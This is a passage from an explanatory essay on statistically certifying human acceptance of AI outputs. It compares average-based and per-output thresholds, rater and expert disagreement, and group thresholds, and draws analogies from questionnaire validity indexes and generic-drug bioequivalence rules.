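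Only DICES contains ratings of AI outputs. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) sampled the toxic comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. In DICES, the people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke unsafe answers, so the low averages don't show how people would rate a chatbot in ordinary use.

### The same spread at a higher average

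The amount of variation between items may carry over better than the averages. If acceptance rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean μ, their variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), while a single yes-or-no rating has variance μ(1 − μ). Differences between items therefore account for 1/(a + b + 1) of the variance of a single rating. This share is 27 percent for the toxic comments and about 10 percent for both D3code and DICES. The illustrative variance components used to compare crossed and nested designs attributed 11 percent of the variance to outputs, close to the figure for DICES.

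Now suppose a system has an average acceptance of 0.9 and its outputs account for the same share of the variance as in these datasets:

| Share of variance due to outputs | Distribution | Outputs below 0.9 | Outputs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as for toxic comments | Beta(2.43, 0.27) | 30% | 3.9% |
| 10%, as for D3code and DICES | Beta(8.06, 0.90) | 38% | 0.3% |

In both cases average acceptance is at least 90 percent, but fewer than 90 percent of raters accept roughly a third of the outputs. As in the earlier Beta examples, the more uneven system has fewer outputs below 90 percent acceptance but more that most people reject, here about 13 times as many.

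Average acceptance would have to be about 0.98 for 95 percent of outputs to reach 0.9, with either amount of variation. That is between the 0.966 that was enough for Beta(a, 1) distributions and the 0.995 needed with no assumption about shape. But the calculation assumes that a system's outputs stay equally uneven as it improves, and they may not. A developer might fix the worst outputs first, or improve everything except one unsupported language.

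*Forest vs Tree* also includes a dataset with hardly any variation between items. When raters answered a five-option question about job-related tweets, the fitted share of the most common answer was 71 percent, with a standard deviation of only about 1 point across tweets. If outputs were that similar, each one's acceptance rate would be close to the average. However, the fit was off by an average of 5 points on the overall category frequencies, and each tweet had only five ratings, so the real tweets may differ more than the fitted ones.

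### Disagreement among human raters

These fits describe how items differ but not how raters differ, because they ignore who gave each rating. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) models both. It uses 101,286 safety ratings that 252 people gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations, including the 350 in the crossed DICES table. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained about 59 percent of the variance on its underlying scale. Conversations account for only about a tenth of the variance in the DICES fit above, so much of the 59 percent probably comes from raters. The comparison is rough because the two analyses use different scales and partly different data.

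Experts can disagree just as much. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. After practicing together for 90 minutes, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness and empathy.

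The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was 0.269, so differences between responses accounted for about 27 percent of the variance, and differences between psychiatrists and noise accounted for the rest. For individual factors, reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall reliability to 0.525, which still counts as only "fair" by the usual standards.

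Raters disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder, by 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Responses about suicide are also the ones a clinic would most want to certify individually. If psychiatrists are split on such a response, collecting more ratings will measure the split more precisely, but the response will still fail a 90 percent threshold.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found large differences between reviewers of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026. One reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below another's for interviews from the same batches. The batch explained 1.4 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent.

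The gap between the stricter reviewer and the other was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and the stricter reviewer flagged critical failures less often. Reviewers mostly agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. An evaluator who corrects only for each reviewer's overall strictness would therefore still misjudge particular kinds of output.

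### Disagreement among AI judges

AI judges also differ, but their disagreement can't be used to measure disagreement among people. The three AI judges in Messing's study rated answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Differences in the judges' leniency and disagreements about particular answers together accounted for about 60 percent of the variance of the estimated average. Differences between answers about the same type of hazard contributed 20.8 percent, and judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions contributed 12.4 percent. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the three terms that involve judges still made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance.

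These percentages aren't comparable with the psychiatrists' 27 percent because they describe an average over 141 answers rather than a single rating. Averaging over answers doesn't reduce the variance due to a judge's general leniency. If we undo the averaging with Messing's formula, differences between answers contribute roughly 20 times as much variance to a single rating as differences in general leniency do, and disagreements about particular answers contribute roughly 50 times as much. The choice of judges can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in the average even though a judge's general leniency has little effect on most individual verdicts.

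### Whether the same people do the rejecting

Neither the average claim nor the every-output claim limits how many outputs a particular person rejects. Every output can have an acceptance rate of 0.9 because the same tenth of people reject everything, as in the table with one strict rater.

How much time each user loses depends on whether the same people reject every draft. In the earlier email assistant example, each draft is accepted by 90 percent of users, and each rejection takes the user ten seconds. If rejections are spread evenly across users, each user loses about 17 minutes over 1,000 drafts. If the same tenth of users reject every draft, each of them loses almost three hours and the others lose no time.

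There is a limit to how many people can be dissatisfied. Suppose the every-output claim holds, and let H be the share of raters who reject at least half of the outputs. At most 10 percent of all ratings are rejections. The raters in H contribute at least 0.5 × H, so

0.5 × H ≤ 0.1, which gives H ≤ 0.2.

At most a fifth of raters can therefore reject half or more of the outputs. This limit is reached if one tenth of raters reject the odd-numbered outputs, another tenth reject the even-numbered ones and everybody else accepts everything. Each output then has an acceptance rate of exactly 0.9.

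Certifying the average gives the same limit on how many people reject half of what they see as certifying every output, because the proof uses only the average. Certifying every output also takes far more ratings. Under a share claim of 95 percent, the limit is about 21 percent.

One psychiatrist was consistently stricter than another when scoring whether responses made the AI's limitations clear. The first gave 92 percent of responses a 2, while the second spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. If a score of 3 or more counted as acceptance, the first would accept almost nothing and the second essentially everything.

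In an interview, the strict expert said that a response got high marks only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A developer could probably satisfy this expert by adding one sentence to each response, which is much easier than fixing hundreds of unrelated faults. But the developer would first have to notice that the rejections come from one person with one complaint. The study had only three experts, so we can't tell from it how common this view is among psychiatrists.

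Sometimes the people who reject an output belong to a recognizable group. In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot promised to wait. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, but only 36 percent of the 25 White raters did. These counts imply that 64 percent of the other 56 raters called it unsafe. The gap between Black and White raters is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points. Typical gaps are probably smaller, because Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration.

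One conversation also can't show whether the same people reject other outputs. Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or ethnicity alone after accounting for other characteristics, except for a mixed category of seven raters. They did find differences when they combined race with gender. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give a rating other than "safe".

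Other datasets give stronger evidence that rejections depend on who is rating. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Tuning an existing toxicity classifier to individual people improved its accuracy by 86 percent on average, which would be impossible if people's objections were mostly random. According to *D3CODE* (2024), raters from China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels from those in other countries. The same text could therefore meet a 90 percent threshold in one country but not in another.

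### Anscombe's paradox

A related problem in voting theory is Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A majority of voters can disagree with the majority's decision on most of the questions put to a vote. Fritsch (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, gives an example with nine voters and seven questions, shown here with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```
              Question
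              1  2  3  4  5  6  7

Voters 1–4    1  1  1  1  1  1  1
Voter 5       1  1  1  0  0  0  0
Voters 6–7    0  0  0  1  1  0  0
Voters 8–9    0  0  0  0  0  1  1
```

"Yes" wins every question with five or six votes. But voters 5 to 9, who are a majority, each voted "no" on at least four of the seven questions.

If we treat the voters as raters and the questions as outputs, each output is accepted by most raters, yet most raters reject most of the outputs. A developer who looked only at each output's acceptance rate would miss this. Withdrawing output 7 would end the paradox, because rater 5 would then accept three of the remaining six outputs.

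The paradox can't occur if the winning side gets at least three-fourths of the votes on average. More generally, if that average is at least 1 − α/2, fewer than a share α of voters can disagree with more than half of the decisions. For an average of 90 percent, α is 0.2, the same fifth as in the calculation above.

A 90 percent threshold therefore rules out a dissatisfied majority, but a lower threshold may not. Just over 60 percent of DICES ratings were "safe". Based on that figure alone, nearly 80 percent of raters could have rated at least half of the conversations something other than "safe".

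### Why raters have to judge several outputs

As with nested designs, you can't tell from one rating per person whether the same people keep rejecting outputs. Suppose a fixed tenth of people reject every output from one system, while each person rejects a random tenth of the outputs from another. With one rating per person, about a tenth of the ratings would be rejections for both systems, so you couldn't distinguish them.

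Two ratings per person are enough to tell these systems apart. If 50 people each judge two random outputs, about five will reject both when a fixed minority does all the rejecting, compared with an average of 0.5 when rejections are scattered. An evaluator who takes three or more double rejections as the sign of a fixed minority will detect one 89 percent of the time, with a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm.

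Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, and finding out how many people reject half or more of the outputs takes more ratings per person. The limit on what K ratings per output can show also applies to ratings per person. If each person judges L outputs, the results determine only the first L moments of the distribution of leniency across people, even with a million people.

An evaluator can certify a share of raters with the same method used for a share of outputs. Suppose 62 randomly chosen people each judge their own random sample of 30 outputs, and a person passes by accepting at least 20. Someone who would accept fewer than half of all outputs has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. If all 62 pass, the evaluator can certify that at least 95 percent of people accept at least half of the outputs.

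This takes 1,860 ratings. A system would almost always pass if each person accepted 90 percent of its outputs, but would pass only about once in 700 tries if the same tenth of people rejected every output. Certifying only 90 percent average acceptance would allow up to 20 percent of people to reject at least half of the outputs.

Raters who stay in a study for a long time also make it possible to compare results over time. In the study of the job-interview agent, the average score hardly changed between March and August, because the stricter reviewer joined in May. Once Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, they found that the agent's score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over that period. They could adjust because one reviewer had reviewed every batch and the other had reviewed nine of them. If a new reviewer had replaced the old one, nobody could have told whether lower scores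 came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

Such analyses require an identifier that links each person's ratings. Pandita and colleagues point out that public benchmarks often omit it. Without it, even a dataset in which everybody rated everything can't show whether a tenth of raters made all the rejections.

### A threshold for each group

An evaluator worried about a particular group can require 90 percent acceptance within that group as well as overall. This extra requirement matters more for smaller groups, because a larger share of their members can reject an output that still reaches 90 percent overall. If a group makes up a share g of the population, that share can be as high as 0.1/g. It is 20 percent for a group that makes up half the population, and everyone in a group that makes up a tenth or less. Black raters made up 22 percent of the DICES panel, so in a population with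 the same makeup, up to 45 percent of Black raters could reject an output that passes overall.

A threshold for each group reduces all of these figures to 10 percent. This prevents the rejections from coming mainly from one of the named groups, but the same tenth of each group could still reject every output.

Certifying 90 percent acceptance separately in each group of raters takes at least 29 raters per group, even if they all accept the output. None of the five racial and ethnic groups in DICES has more than 25, so the panel, though large by the standards of AI evaluation, couldn't certify any conversation for any group. If the true acceptance rate is 95 percent in each of the five groups, an output needs about 300 ratings per group, or 1,500 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of passing in all five.

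Certifying each group's average acceptance takes far fewer ratings. A total of 1,500 is enough for the whole system, provided each person rates one output. This would reveal a group that rejects far more outputs than other groups do, but it could miss a few outputs that offend only that group.

The evaluator also has to choose the right groups. With separate thresholds for each gender and each ethnicity, the evaluator could miss objections that are common only among South Asian women, but adding a threshold for every combination would soon require more raters than are available. Community Notes avoids this by estimating each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, but that only works for people who have rated many notes.

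Group thresholds also give small groups a veto. If more than a tenth of a group would reject any answer written by an AI, no improvement to the answers will make the system meet that group's threshold. The evaluator then has to decide whether the objection is a reason to withhold the system from everyone or only to offer that group an alternative. Asking people why they reject an output, as Jafari and colleagues did, helps distinguish such objections from ones a developer can fix.

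## The same choice in questionnaire design and drug approval

Long before anybody rated chatbots, nurse researchers and drug regulators had to choose between checking an average and checking the individual results behind it. The researchers wanted to know whether experts consider the questions in a new questionnaire relevant, and the regulators whether patients absorb a generic drug the way they absorb the original.

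### The content validity index

Before using a new questionnaire, such as one on pain after surgery, its developers often ask a few experts to rate the relevance of each item. The share of experts who call an item relevant is its item-level content validity index. This index is a sample estimate of the item's equivalent of p_i for an output.

Researchers also report one index for the whole questionnaire. In *The content validity index* (2006), Polit and Beck found that nurse researchers were computing this index in two ways without acknowledging it. Some averaged the item-level indexes, while others took the share of items that every expert accepted, known as universal agreement. Polit and Beck could not always work out from the published results which method a study had used.

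The two methods can give different values for the same ratings. Suppose three experts rate ten items. All three experts accept seven of the items, and two of the three accept each of the others:

| Number of items | Experts who accept each | Item-level index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The experts accept 27 times out of 30, so the average is 0.90, but universal agreement is only 0.70.

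Universal agreement is the stricter index, but it can give a higher score to the questionnaire with the worst item. If the three rejections all fell on one item, the average would still be 0.90 and universal agreement would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, even though every expert would now judge that item irrelevant. This happens because an item with one objection lowers the index as much as an item with three.

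A minimum for each item avoids this. In 1986, the nurse researcher Mary Lynn proposed that panels of five or fewer experts should accept an item unanimously, and that at least 0.78 of a larger panel should accept it. Polit, Beck and Owen suggested 0.78 for panels of three or more in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007). An item accepted by four of five experts scores 0.80, so it fails Lynn's rule but passes the later one. The three items at 0.67 fail both rules, even though the questionnaire averages 0.90.

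Polit, Beck and Owen derived their threshold by correcting the index for chance agreement with a version of the kappa statistic. The corrected index is (index − c)/(1 − c), where c is the probability of getting the same number of acceptances by guessing. Three experts tossing coins would produce exactly two acceptances 37.5 percent of the time, so an index of 0.67 falls to 0.47. Seven acceptances from nine experts are much less likely by chance, so 0.78 falls only to 0.76.

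### What a few experts can show

Beating coin tossing is weak evidence of how many experts in general would accept an item. If all three experts on a randomly chosen panel accept it, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that at least 37 percent of such experts would. That figure rises to 55 percent if five out of five accept, and is 45 percent if seven out of nine do. Certifying 90 percent acceptance takes 29 acceptances out of 29, as it does for an AI output, and a developer who struggles to find five specialists in a rare disease won't find 29.

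Universal agreement also depends on the size of the panel. If 90 percent of experts would accept each item, three experts will all accept about 73 percent of the items on average, five experts 59 percent, and ten experts 35 percent. The 0.70 in the ten-item example is roughly the score a questionnaire would get if every item had a true acceptance rate of 0.9. Adding experts would lower the score even if the items stayed the same.

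The item-level index is still useful for finding items that developers may need to reword or drop. It uses the same ratings as the average, so it requires no extra ratings. An evaluator with three ratings per AI output could also use them to choose outputs for review, although many of those outputs would be fine.

### Average absorption of generic drugs

For drugs, checking individuals is more expensive. Two products with the same active molecule can deliver it to the blood in different amounts and at different speeds. *Statistical issues in bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) describes a trial of two dry powders containing formoterol, an asthma drug. The same company had developed both, but their potency differed fourfold, which surprised the trial's designers.

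Regulators therefore ask the maker of a generic for a bioequivalence study instead of a full program of clinical trials. Typically 12 to 30 people, often healthy volunteers, take both products on separate occasions in random order. Researchers take repeated blood samples and compare the two products on total exposure to the drug and peak concentration.

The usual test uses the ratio of the two products' averages, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The generic passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for this ratio lies entirely between 80 and 125 percent. This is equivalent to testing the ratio against each limit separately, with a 5 percent error rate per test. Because the generic has to pass both tests, they need no correction for multiple testing, and the same is true of the tests for a fixed list of outputs. With 24 volunteers, if one person's measurements vary from day to day with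 a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the observed ratio has to be between about 88 and 113 percent for the generic to pass.

Patients correspond to outputs in this comparison, because an average can hide their individual results. Suppose half of all patients absorb 100 units from the original drug and 150 from the generic, while the other half absorb 150 from the original and 100 from the generic. The two drugs have the same average, but every patient who switches to the generic absorbs either 50 percent more or a third less.

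With the same day-to-day variation, this generic would pass a trial with 100 volunteers more than 99 percent of the time. It would pass a trial with 24 only about 38 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a generic that each person absorbs exactly like the original. Differences between people widen the confidence interval, so a small trial gives some protection against them. Averaging one yes-or-no rating per output gives no such protection, because the variance of the average is the same however much the outputs differ.

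### Counting individual patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once judged generic drugs by the results of individual volunteers. Under its 75/75 rule, at least 75 percent of the volunteers in a trial had to absorb between 75 and 125 percent as much of the drug from the generic as from the original. In a trial with 24 volunteers, at least 18 had to be within that range.

This is a very lenient test of the wider population. If just under 75 percent of people would have a ratio within the range, there is still a 61 percent chance that at least 18 of the 24 volunteers will. But the rule is too strict for drugs whose absorption varies a lot from day to day in the same person. If that variation is 30 percent, only about 46 percent of people will have a ratio within the range even when both tablets come from the same bottle. An identical generic would then pass less than 1 percent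 of the time.

In 1990 the statisticians Anderson and Hauck proposed a valid test to replace the rule. The regulator chooses the share of people for whom the products must match, and the binomial distribution gives the number of volunteers who must be within the range. For a share of 75 percent and a 5 percent error rate, at least 22 of 24 volunteers must be within the range, or all 11 of 11 if the test allows no exceptions. This is a share claim, and the 59-of-59 rule is the same test with a share of 95 percent and no exceptions.

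Anderson and Hauck's test limits false approvals, but it uses only one observed ratio for each person. It can't distinguish someone who really absorbs the two products differently from someone whose absorption happened to be low on one of the days. A single rating of an output is ambiguous in the same way.

### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

Giving each volunteer both products twice makes it possible to separate the two explanations. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) recommends four periods for such a study, with half of the volunteers taking the generic first and the other half the original first, and everyone alternating after that. The guidance describes three criteria, which use these quantities on the log scale:

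- m_T and m_R are the average absorption of the generic (the test product) and of the original (the reference).
- V_T and V_R are the total variances, including differences between people.
- W_T and W_R are the variances within one person from dose to dose.
- D is the variance between people in how the two products compare, called the subject-by-formulation interaction.

The criteria are then

average: (m_T − m_R)² ≤ (ln 1.25)²

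population: [(m_T − m_R)² + V_T − V_R]/V_R ≤ θ_P

individual: [(m_T − m_R)² + D + W_T − W_R]/W_R ≤ θ_I

where θ_P and θ_I are limits that the regulator sets. For products with little variation, a constant replaces the variance in the denominator, because otherwise the criteria would be needlessly strict.

In the example with the two reversed groups, both products have the same average and total variance, so the generic meets the first two criteria. Only the individual criterion includes D, which here is (ln 1.5)², or 0.164, more than three times the squared difference in averages that the average criterion allows.

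Anderson and Hauck's test limits the share of patients who react differently, while the individual criterion limits a sum of variances and a squared difference. Deriving a limit on the share from that sum requires an inequality or an assumed distribution, as with the variance of p_i. If the averages are equal and D is 0.15², about 14 percent of patients fall outside the range of 80 to 125 percent under a normal distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes no particular distribution, allows up to 45 percent.

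Because the individual criterion adds everything into one number, it also lets a strength make up for a weakness. If W_R is 0.09 and W_T is 0.04, the generic's steadier absorption cancels out a 25 percent difference in average absorption, and the generic scores about the same as an exact copy. To limit this, the FDA also required the estimated ratio of the averages to be between 80 and 125 percent.

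### The dispute over switching patients

The main argument for the individual criterion concerns patients who already take the original and do well on it. According to *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001), the criterion is meant to ensure that such a patient can switch to the generic without any change in efficacy or safety. The article also credits the criterion with detecting products that are less consistent from dose to dose and encouraging researchers to recruit a more varied group of volunteers.

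PhRMA, the trade association of large American drug companies, reviewed the FDA's 1999 draft in *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000). It called the new concepts intuitively reasonable and the statistics reasonably sound, but found no published clinical evidence to justify the extra burden on companies and consumers. It worried that trading averages against variances could do the public more harm than good.

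PhRMA's members had a stake in the outcome, but it isn't obvious which outcome favored them. Stricter tests would have cost them money when they changed their own products, but would also have made it harder for generics to compete with them. The lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because standard trials give each subject each product only once and so can't isolate D. PhRMA opposed a trial period to collect more repeated-dose data, arguing that simulations and the FDA's existing data would reveal nearly as much. But a simulation can't show how often real patients react differently to two products.

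Senn questioned whether regulators should require switchability at all. In Senn's view, the purpose of drug approval is to make sure that a new patient can expect a benefit at an acceptable risk. A company that runs its own full clinical trials doesn't have to prove that patients can switch to its product from a competitor's. Novartis and AstraZeneca, for example, both sold formoterol, and AstraZeneca had developed its version independently. Senn saw no reason to demand more of a third company just because it ran a cheaper bioequivalence study instead.

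Senn also argued that patients who switch usually run a smaller risk than new patients. Suppose the original and the generic each work for 90 percent of patients, and both work for 87 percent. A new patient has a 90 percent chance of success with either one. A patient who does well on the original has a 0.87/0.90, or 96.7 percent, chance of doing well on the generic. Having both on the market also helps more people, since at least one works for 93 percent of patients.

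Still, about 3 percent of the patients who did well on the original would lose something by switching. Senn accepted this and suggested protecting them in another way, by barring insurers from making doctors switch patients. Without such a rule, the argument for testing switchability is stronger.

### What regulators require now

Regulators kept the average criterion. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), an international guideline for ordinary tablets and capsules, requires the 90 percent confidence interval to lie between 80.00 and 125.00 percent, with data from at least 12 people. It normally recommends healthy volunteers, to reduce variation unrelated to the products. The FDA began applying the guideline in October 2024. It took effect in the European Union on January 25, 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Guideline M13A on bioequivalence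 for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms*.

The individual criterion fell out of use. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft revision of its 2001 guidance, described the individual approach as "not currently used in the regulatory setting". The agency used the population approach mainly for certain laboratory tests. The draft became final on May 29, 2026, as *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced the 2001 guidance and added detail on the population approach. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), a companion guidance for makers of generics, recommends the average approach.

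If a drug's absorption varies by 30 percent or more within the same person, companies may use limits that widen with how much absorption of the original drug varies. Under the formula in the 2022 draft, a within-person standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale would widen the limits to about 70 and 143 percent, but the estimated ratio still has to be between 80 and 125 percent.

The FDA is stricter about narrow therapeutic index drugs, for which a small difference in dose or blood concentration can cause life-threatening reactions or serious treatment failure. Volunteers take each product twice, and the generic has to meet both the ordinary limits and limits scaled to the original's variation. The generic's absorption also can't vary much more from dose to dose than the original's. Such a study provides the data to estimate D, but none of the three tests in the 2022 draft limits it. Even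 for these drugs, the FDA doesn't require a company to show that nearly every patient absorbs the two products alike.

International rules for both kinds of drugs are still in preparation. In early 2026, the FDA expected a draft in June 2027.

### From patients to AI outputs

Drug regulators rejected the individual criterion even though it only doubled the number of doses per volunteer. In the earlier example, certifying each of 100 outputs took nearly 300 times as many ratings as certifying their average. But AI evaluators lack a reason that regulators have for trusting averages, so the regulators' decision may be a weaker precedent for certifying only the average than it seems.

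The original drug and the generic contain the same molecule. A patient's weight or liver function affects the absorption of both, so it largely cancels out of the ratio between the two absorptions. If that ratio is the same for everybody, the average ratio applies to each patient. Senn cites a trial of the epilepsy drug phenytoin in which 26 volunteers took each of two products twice. Absorption differed from person to person, but the trial showed that people could switch between the products.

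Nothing similar makes a chatbot's answers alike. A good answer about parking and a bad one about overdoses may have little in common except the model that produced them. The ratings of toxic comments and chatbot conversations show that acceptance rates differ between items. Before relying on the average for individual outputs, an evaluator would have to show that the outputs have similar acceptance rates, which takes repeated ratings of each output.

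Senn's argument about protection also applies only partly to AI. A patient who does badly on a generic can often notice and go back to the original, and someone who uses an AI to draft emails can likewise reject a bad draft. But someone who follows a wrong answer about an overdose may not get a second chance, and has no earlier experience with that answer to judge it by.

The wider limits for highly variable drugs suggest comparing outputs with a reference instead of a fixed threshold. If only 70 percent of people accept a careful human answer to a divisive question, there may be no answer that 90 percent would accept. An evaluator could have the same people rate both the human's and the AI's answers, and certify that the AI's acceptance rate is at most a few points lower. This is a different claim from "accepted by 90 percent of raters", and its value would depend on the quality of the human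 answers.

Replacing one version of a model with another raises a question much like switchability. Even if both versions give acceptable answers to 90 percent of prompts, up to 10 percent of all prompts may have gone from an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one, with as many going the other way. New users wouldn't notice a difference, but a company that relies on a fixed set of prompts might find that several have stopped working. To detect such changes, the evaluator has to test both versions on the same prompts and collect enough ratings of each answer to tell a real change from a difference between raters.
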